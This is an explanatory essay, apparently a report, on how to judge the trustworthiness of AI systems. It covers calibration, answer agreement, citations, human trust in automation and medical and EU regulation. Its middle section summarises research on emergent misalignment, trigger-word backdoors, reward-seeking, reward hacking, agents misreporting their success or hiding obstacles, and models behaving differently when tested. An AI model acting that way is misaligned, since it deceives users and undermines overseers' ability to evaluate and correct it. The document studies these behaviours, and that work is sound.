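The system is calibrated for medicine, law, common topics and rare topics, each taken as a whole. But it is 10 points off in each of the four combinations, such as rare topics in medicine, and so it is 10 points off for every question.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to repair such a system. An engineer looks for a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, and changes the stated confidence there to match the record. In the bookkeeper's case, 80% would become 65% for drug interactions. Because groups overlap, correcting one can open a gap in another, so the engineer has to repeat the process. It eventually ends because every correction makes the predictions more accurate overall by at least a fixed amount.

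The repair needs answers that have been marked right or wrong. Measuring a true rate of 80% to within 5 points either way takes about 250 marked answers at that confidence level in each group. Ten confidence levels would require 2,500 per group, although one answer can count towards several groups. In smaller groups, the measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are partly noise, and an engineer would do better to combine the results with those from similar groups, as in partial pooling. The groups can't be narrowed to single claims, because a group of one answer is either 100% or 0% right, and finding out which requires checking the claim itself.

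### Asking again

A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues improved on this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) by grouping answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If the answers fall into many groups, the model is probably making something up. The researchers designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, not mistakes that a model has learned and repeats.

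As with rewording a question, agreement helps less when those repeated mistakes are common. Suppose a model gives the right answer every time on 800 of 1,000 questions and is wrong on the other 200. Its answers vary on 80 of those 200, and it repeats the same wrong answer on the other 120. A user who ignores the varying answers is left with 920, of which 800 are right, so the rate rises from 80% to 87%. If the model repeated 190 of its 200 mistakes, the rate would rise only to 81%.

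Asking a different model is a limited test because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper also found that the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A second model's agreement is therefore some evidence for a claim, but weaker evidence than agreement from a second pharmacist who trained separately and used different reference books.

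### Opening the source

Citations can be much better evidence than confidence or agreement, because a user can open them. But a cited source might not exist, or might not say what the answer attributes to it. The study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references concerned nonexistent sources. Sources that don't support the answer seem to be more common. Also in 2025, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, by Kevin Wu and colleagues, tested seven models on 800 medical questions and compared the statements in their answers with the sources cited. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of individual statements.

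An unsupported statement may still be true, so these figures are not error rates. But given these figures, a user shouldn't take a link alone as a sign that somebody has confirmed the claim. If the bookkeeper opens her assistant's link to the official leaflet for her painkiller, and reads that people taking her blood-pressure drug should not use it, she no longer needs to trust the assistant about that, because she is relying on the manufacturer and the regulator instead. A dishonest assistant could still mislead her by choosing one favourable source and leaving out three unfavourable ones, so an opened citation is safer when she would have chosen the source herself.

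### When a claim has no check of its own

An AI's stated confidence, its repeated agreement and links the reader has not opened would all be worthless coming from a liar. They are further outputs of the same system, and they deserve belief only to the extent that similar signals from that system have been reliable before. They are therefore track-record evidence, even though they accompany a particular claim.

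A system's confidence can be useful even when many of its answers are wrong. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions at 95% confidence and the other 400 at 10%, and is calibrated at both levels. It gets only 610 right, but a user who acts only on the 600 confident answers will be wrong just 30 times. A more accurate system whose confidence never varies could be less useful to her. It is therefore worth measuring how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as how many it gets right.

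That record is harder to get, however. Suppose the assistant tells the bookkeeper that it is 90% sure about the painkiller. To judge how reliable that figure is, she would need many marked answers about drug interactions, also given at 90%. The 20 answers that her pharmacist might mark would roughly show its accuracy on the subject, but perhaps only four or five of them would be at 90%. She could easily test its confidence about sums, but the results may not show how reliable its confidence about drugs is.

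At midnight she could still ask the assistant for something she can check, such as where in the leaflet to look. If the leaflet doesn't mention the combination, she has only the assistant's record on drug interactions, or on the most similar subjects, to go on. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. She might accept a 10% risk of error about a tax form that she can correct later, but refuse the same risk with a tablet when she could wait for the pharmacy to open at nine.

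## Faults that affect a whole AI system

The best argument for judging an AI system as a whole is that all its answers come from one trained model, so a single fault could affect every subject. Even if the bookkeeper's assistant has an excellent record on drug interactions, she could be wrong to rely on it if it has a fault that doesn't show up in the answers people have checked.

A very capable model could give a wrong answer because its training favoured answers that looked good over answers that were true. This fault differs from a lack of ability, which the general factors in benchmark scores measure.

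### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding exercises in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Some praised dictators or said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

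*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control is more informative because it kept the insecure code and changed only the reason for writing it, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something closer to a willingness to harm the person asking.

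Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger word. About half of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned when the word was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. Anyone who tested this model without knowing the word would have found almost nothing wrong, however many questions they asked.

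Later work looked for the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models to give wrong advice on one subject, such as health or car maintenance. They traced it to patterns of activity inside the model. The most important pattern was also active when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to undo most of the misbehavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the problem as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. On either account, a model's answers on many subjects depend on something they have in common.

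The damage can stay within one subject. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model that gave bad advice about medicine and behaved normally elsewhere. But they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly across subjects, which was easier to learn.

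These experiments show that one cause can affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in products, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful training examples, and even then most answers were normal. A misaligned answer is also different from a false one, since a model that praises dictators may still correctly identify dangerous painkillers. Betley and colleagues found more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, so the damage extended somewhat to factual questions.

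### Learning to please the grader

A shared fault could also come from ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do the tasks, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second outcome reward-seeking. They point out that a reward-seeking model can look exactly like one that has learned to do the tasks whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

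Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could fake its test results but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. This model is reward-seeking but has not hacked anything. Someone who checked its work would find it honest, but would learn nothing about what the model would do if no grader could catch it.

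To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then does what it believes the grader wants, the model is following the grader.

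The documents had to put the two parties in conflict, because when they described only one party's wishes in early trials, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on a set of short programming tasks.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

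| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed about the grader. The researchers also tested the models on harmless choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader's side grew on average during training, while their preferences between other parties changed little.

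Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a related experiment on how badly such a model might behave if nobody intervened. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

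The o3 figures shouldn't be applied directly to the assistants people use, for two reasons. OpenAI adds safety training before it releases a model, and the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 was trained differently, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

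Some theoretical work tries to predict when training will favour working out what the grader wants over narrow tricks. In a training run of 10,000 attempts, a trick that works on only one kind of task can earn reward in about 1,000 attempts if the run covers ten kinds, but in only about ten if it covers 1,000. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts, so it gains an advantage as variety increases. *Physics of RL* develops a toy mathematical model of this competition. In the model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting frequency, the variety needed rises by roughly the same factor each time.

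Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) present a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This matters for general assistants because varied training also makes them useful on many subjects. But this is a prediction, and varied training could also favour doing the task properly, which works across environments when the grader is good.

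A reward-seeking assistant is a problem for anyone who judges an AI claim by claim, because it would do best on the claims people can check. Graders can mark sums and programs accurately, so the assistant has to be right to score well on them. When nobody can check an answer, a convincing one may score as well as a true one.

### Honesty in different settings

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between settings in the same model. They expect that a model might think about graders when it writes code, because that resembles its training, but not in ordinary conversation. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If they are right, a fault can have a single origin in training and still affect some settings much more than others.

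*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports results that fit this picture. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, and it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. A single honesty score would have hidden the change. It could matter a good deal to the bookkeeper, whose assistant might answer her without saying that it had failed to open the official leaflet for her painkiller.

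The same model can also behave very differently depending on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which six leading models worked as teams of agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The habit carried over to new work. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

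The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures each model's reward hacking as its average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The average doesn't show whether a model cheats a little everywhere or a lot in a few places, but it does set a minimum for the number of scenarios in which the model cheats. Since the rate in any scenario can't exceed 100%, a model with an average of 62.8% must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

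| Model | Average rate of cheating | Fewest scenarios that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

The two models at the bottom must cheat in at least half of the scenarios, so a broad verdict on them is reasonable, at least for tasks like these. For the models at the top, the average doesn't show whether the cheating is spread across scenarios or confined to a few. GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat in one run in five of a single scenario and never in the others. A company would then want to know whether its own work resembled that scenario, and it could check, because Gray Swan releases its data for each environment. The averages are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error that Faisal gives as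 1.2% to 7.8%.

The ranking also depends on the fault. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were reading. Resisting an attack is different from being honest, so a user who wants a single verdict on a system's safety would have to decide how to weigh the two.

Rates also differ in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted a failing test. Like the Gray Swan figures, this rate is for agents doing practical tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would misstate a medical fact.

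Still, differences between settings don't rule out a shared cause. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's view that cheating depends substantially on how developers trained a model, not only on how capable it is. OpenAI's GPT-5 models cheated mostly by attacking other systems and searching the internet, while Anthropic's Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. A user who knows how a system was trained therefore knows something relevant to all of its answers, even if the effect varies.

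Asking an AI system whether it has cheated is not a good way to find out. When the institute, AISI, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit attempts to cheat. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

### How a shared fault lowers trust everywhere

A simple example shows how much a possible fault should matter. The figures are invented. Suppose that a sound system is right about 95% of the claims its user can't check, in every subject. There is a 5% chance that the system has a fault that lowers this to 50%, while leaving its answers on checkable claims as good as before. The expected accuracy on an uncheckable claim is then

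(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.50) = 0.9275, or about 93%.

The reduction is only about two points, but it applies to every such subject at once. Suppose the user relies on 100 uncheckable claims, five in each of 20 subjects. If each subject had its own separate 5% chance of a fault, she would expect faults in about one subject and roughly seven errors overall. If all the subjects shared a single 5% chance of a fault, she would still expect roughly seven errors, but she would have a 95% chance of about five and a 5% chance of about 50. Spreading her questions over many subjects therefore doesn't protect her against a shared fault, as it would against separate ones.

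Checking more sums doesn't help either. We assumed that a faulty system does as well on sums as a sound one, so the chance of a fault is still 5% after 10,000 correct sums. If the fault also lowered accuracy on sums to 50%, ten correct sums in a row would reduce its probability to less than 1 in 10,000. However many checks there are, they help detect a fault only if it would change their results. The assumption behind partial pooling therefore fails for a fault that doesn't affect sums.

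To reduce the 5%, the user needs evidence that would look different if the fault were present. She could get it from experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues, from what researchers can see of a model's internal activity, or by having someone mark answers that she couldn't check herself. If her pharmacist marks 20 answers about drug interactions and finds 19 correct, a fault this severe is very unlikely, provided the assistant answered as it would have at midnight. But an assistant may answer differently when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer the testers seemed to want. Answers from ordinary use that nobody had planned to mark would therefore be better evidence.

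If the fault affects all uncheckable subjects alike, the pharmacist's marks would also be evidence about law and tax. Good results in one subject would then count as evidence about the others, just as bad results would. But the good results would show only that the fault is absent. An assistant without the fault might still be right only 70% of the time about rare diseases. The example's figure of 95% therefore needs separate evidence for each subject.

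Evidence that the system has a fault has a larger effect than evidence that it doesn't. In the example, expected accuracy on uncheckable claims falls below 90% once the chance of a fault passes 11%, and to 72.5% when the chance is 50%. Someone with separate good reasons to trust the assistant about tax, drugs and contracts could lose them all by learning one fact about how its developer trained it. Evidence about the whole system can therefore remove the reasons to trust it on a particular subject, although it can't establish that trust.

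People often disagree about how much to raise the estimated chance of a fault. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that GPT-6 Astra's good test results deserve suspicion because GPT-5.6 Sol behaved badly and OpenAI released Astra less than two months later, plausibly after training it in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The post's argument is a legitimate use of evidence about origins, and it is stronger if Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, but it depends on a guess about how similar the training was. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar inference, from cheating on minor tasks to trouble where more is at stake. The results on insecure code make this inference plausible,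 but it needs testing for each model because the settings differ.

Even a well-founded doubt about a system applies only to claims that a user accepts because the system made them. A serious fault in Claude would be no reason to doubt the factors of RSA-896, because anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

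## How people and institutions assign trust to AI

Advice to trust an AI system about tax but not about drugs helps only if people can trust selectively. Psychologists studied this ability long before chatbots existed, using factory controllers, autopilots and warning lights. They found that people can hold separate opinions of a system's parts, but a fault in one part often changes how they treat the rest.

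### Trust in one function

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

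Trust can fail to fit a system in several ways. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. This is a property of the user, unlike the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Trust has good resolution when large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It has high functional specificity when it attaches to a particular function or mode, and low specificity when it reflects the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, such as those after a chatbot is updated.

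Trusting an AI assistant more in some domains than in others is a case of functional specificity. Lee and See expect specific trust to reduce both misuse and disuse, but not to follow automatically from giving people the right information, because people often judge by category or feeling instead of by calculation.

### Gauges, oxygen masks and light switches

In the 1990s Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in one subsystem could change without any change in trust in the others. In another early experiment, distrust of one function spread to a different function of the same component, but not to an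 independent component. A general AI model resembles a single component with many functions, so this result suggests that a user's distrust of one function would spread to others.

Later experiments found that trust also spreads between separate components. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judging each aid by its own record. Researchers call this pattern system-wide trust.

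Rice, Winter and colleagues later described the study's design and weaknesses in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants were free to ignore them. The sample was small and came from one university. With only two gauges, a faulty aid made up half of the system. Follow-up experiments therefore used four gauges and then eight, of which only one was unreliable, and found the same effect. In the eight-gauge version, false alarms damaged trust in the other gauges more than missed faults did. More information and feedback improved participants' performance in the four-gauge experiment, but system-wide trust persisted in nearly all conditions.

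Some spreading of trust between gauges is reasonable, since partial pooling also lets one gauge's record affect the estimate for another. Suppose one gauge has been right 20 times out of 20 and another 15 out of 20, which is 87.5% overall. If the overall record counts as ten extra answers for each gauge, the estimates are about 96% and 79%. After ten times as many trials with the same success rates, they move to 99% and 76%. Someone with a single figure for the system would still put both at 87.5%. Complete pooling is a mistake once there is enough evidence to tell the gauges apart.

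People were less clearly mistaken in Rice and colleagues' own experiments. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the failure. Those who read about the failure also trusted devices such as the autopilot and the landing gear less. In the second, 120 people imagined a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning light lowered trust in equipment such as the brakes. One airline maintains the whole aircraft, so a passenger who knows nothing else about the landing gear might reasonably take the masks as a sign of poor maintenance, even though Rice and colleagues describe the devices as unrelated. The size of the loss of trust was related to how negatively people said they felt when automation fails, and not to their age, income or education.

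Lopez and colleagues tried to get people to judge the parts of a system separately by giving each part its own voice. They had 82 students adjust the lights in a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. For some students, one assistant handled all four rooms. For the others, each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. Everything worked for 12 rounds. Then the living-room lights dropped to 60% reliability for 48 rounds, while the lights in the other rooms kept working every time. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 before and after the change.

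| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only in the living room. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, which were working perfectly, but there it rose. Lopez and colleagues take this as evidence of system-wide trust, because only the living room had become less reliable. One could equally say that the students with one assistant discriminated better, since they ended up with a larger and more accurate gap in trust between the good rooms and the bad one. Lopez and colleagues consider this reading but prefer their own. Both groups used the living-room automation less, and the number of voices had no statistically clear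 effect on how much they used the automation in any room.

These experiments don't show that people are incapable of specific trust. The students had an easy task and no time pressure, whereas most of the gauge experiments kept people busy. Lopez and colleagues also point out that only three studies in this field ran over several days, and that these were among the few in which people lost trust only in the faulty part. Someone who uses the same assistant for a year may learn when to trust it better than someone in an hour-long experiment, but only in subjects where she finds out about its mistakes.

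### How people generalise from a model's answers

A gauge does one thing, so the operator at least knows what the parts of the system are, but users of a language model have to decide for themselves which questions belong together. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people do this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

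For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy would be unlikely to affect beliefs about arithmetic. When people did generalise, they went by how closely related the subjects seemed and how hard the questions seemed. They also reacted more to mistakes. A program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgements predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one.

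Inferring how someone will do on one task from how they did on another is sensible when judging people. Somebody who can apply Hume's moral philosophy can usually tell which of two acts is plainly wrong, but Llama-2, a model from 2023, answered a question about Hume correctly and failed a question that asked which of two acts was plainly wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research in which people predicted performance from one task to another well for humans but poorly for language models.

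Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics. If she then asks each model 100 questions in each subject she trusts it with, the first gets all 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300 right. The second model gives her 100 more right answers but also 100 wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is often true in medicine but seldom true when she is looking for ideas.

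The paper's evidence that this happened with real models is weak. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with their own estimate of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. It came last for a user who demands 99% confidence, but the eight models' scores for that user ranged only from .379 to .392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. All eight models are now old. The finding about people may last, though their habits could also change as they get used to AI.

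Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reprints the abstract of a study that found people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, so they infer too much from its failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks also discourage people from using a system. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents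 on average and those who saw it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bids also responded only weakly to the tool's record. If participants were indifferent to risk, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward implies that they expected a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, while the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution. Caution may partly explain it, as may doubt about writing a good prompt, since participants had to describe the new diagrams themselves.

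Surveys suggest that people vary their trust by task, but partly for the wrong reasons. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that university students trusted the chatbot more on tasks that seemed more factual, even where this did not match what ChatGPT could do. The bookkeeper's question about her painkiller seems as factual as a sum. If she uses the same cue as those students, she may feel entitled to trust the answer just because the question seems factual.

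Trust can also spread from one AI system to others. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on the use of AI in government. People who learned that an algorithm had failed generalised from the failure more broadly than people who learned that a human had failed. Longoni and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AI systems as more alike than humans are. This is broader than source-level trust, because people are judging systems that may have different makers and training. Generalising in this way can be reasonable when two systems are built on the same model or tend to make the same mistakes. But a faulty formula for calculating benefits is hardly evidence about a program that reads X-rays.

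### Consultants at the edge of a model's abilities

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether professionals know when to rely on AI in their own work. They assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that the study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and was published in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, so its results concern a model several generations old.

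One assignment, in 18 parts, was to develop and market a new product. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster, and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The other assignment was a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer, compared with only 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

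The researchers designed the business case to make GPT-4 fail, so the drop of about 19 points doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary consulting. Current models may well solve that case. But the experiment shows that relevant expertise is not enough, because many of the consultants accepted a wrong answer to a problem that most of them could solve on their own. Both assignments were normal consulting work, so a general judgment about whether to trust AI on "business" would have been too broad to help them catch the error.

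### What retail trust asks of the user

The practical objection to judging AI claim by claim, or even subject by subject, is that users lack the time and knowledge to do it, especially where they most need help. Suppose the bookkeeper uses her assistant for 15 subjects and wants to check 20 answers in each. At ten minutes an answer, that would take 50 hours. She would get only a rough accuracy figure for each subject, and an update to the model could make those figures obsolete. A pharmacist could quickly check the assistant's answers about common painkillers, but has little need to ask it about them.

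Lee and See's account of what trust is for supports this objection. They say people rely on trust in place of supervision when they cannot watch everything, and as a guide when a system is too complex to understand fully.

A defender of retail trust can reply that users need to check only what matters. The bookkeeper can accept a recipe on the assistant's word and save her effort for checking what it says about the tablet. This helps, but she has to notice which answers are both important and doubtful, which the consultants failed to do. Another reply is that somebody else can decide which answers deserve trust. Most people already rely on this with human experts. Lee and See, citing the psychologist Roderick Kramer, say that we trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, whatever we know about the individual. A pharmacist's licence works in the same way, but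 it covers only one field, so nobody takes it as a reason to believe her about tax. Her customers can trust her within that field without examining anything themselves.

Lee and See describe trust that rests on a role as fragile when circumstances stop being normal or when someone turns out not to belong to the trusted category. In one experiment they mention, people cooperated under binding contracts, and their trust declined substantially once the contracts were removed. Official approval could likewise give users confidence that disappears after one scandal, or that they extend to uses nobody approved.

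### Approval for one use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical AI devices for a stated intended use. In 2018, for example, it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients, the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this eye disease. It did not cover glaucoma, and it restricted which cameras clinics could use.

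Such limits matter because the same program can be much less informative in another group. In a clinic where a quarter of the patients have the damage, about 74% of the positive results will be correct, compared with about 30% where only one in twenty has it. This is the base-rate problem from the argument about scientific theories, except that a regulator can find out how common the disease is. Approval by use is therefore suited to catching failures that a test of the model alone would miss because they depend on the patients, the equipment or how staff act on the result.

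The quality of medical device authorisation depends on the evidence behind each decision. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial. Updates also pose a problem because an authorisation applies to the product that the regulator reviewed. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of specified changes, so they can make some improvements without a new application each time.

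A general assistant fits this system badly. Intended use depends largely on what the maker says a product is for, and an assistant sold for everyday help can still answer questions about drugs. Regulators would need a list of uses to approve it use by use, but people invent new ones every day. Requiring approval for every use would deny the bookkeeper many harmless answers, while requiring it for only a few would leave her to judge the rest without a regulator's help.

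### Rules for a whole model

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content, and tell companies that build products on a model what it can and cannot do. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

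A provider can release its model without a regulator agreeing that it is accurate, and could meet all these duties with a model that is poor at pharmacology. The duties suit problems that begin in the model and can appear in any product built on it, such as a fault from training or the ability to help with a cyberattack. Suppose 200 products use one model that behaves well except when a trigger word appears. Regulators who looked only at uses would check each product separately and see only the answers relevant to it, so they could miss the fault every time. Specialists with access to the model could look for the fault once for all 200 products.

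This breadth is efficient, but it limits how deeply any one subject is tested. If an evaluator spreads 1,000 questions evenly over 20 subjects, 50 of them will be about medicine, and perhaps none about the bookkeeper's two drugs. The compute threshold has a similar limitation. It is a rough sign of how capable a model might be, and a smaller model used in a hospital can do serious harm while staying far below it. Besides its model-level rules, the Act sets requirements for systems whose intended purpose it counts as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

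The two kinds of oversight work better if information passes between them. Regulators might approve a hospital program because of a good trial, and evaluators might later discover that the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test. The trial results would then be in doubt, along with those of every other product built on that model. To act on the discovery, regulators would need a record of which model and version each approved product contains.

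Users would still have to know what an approval covers. A company could build an authorised drug-interaction checker into the bookkeeper's general assistant, where tested and untested answers would appear in the same window and style. She might then assume the approval also covers whatever she asks next. Labelling the authorised answers, or giving the checker its own name, might help her tell the two kinds of answer apart. But in the smart-home experiment, separate voices changed what people said about their trust and had no clear effect on what they used, so a company should test whether a label or name changes what its customers do.
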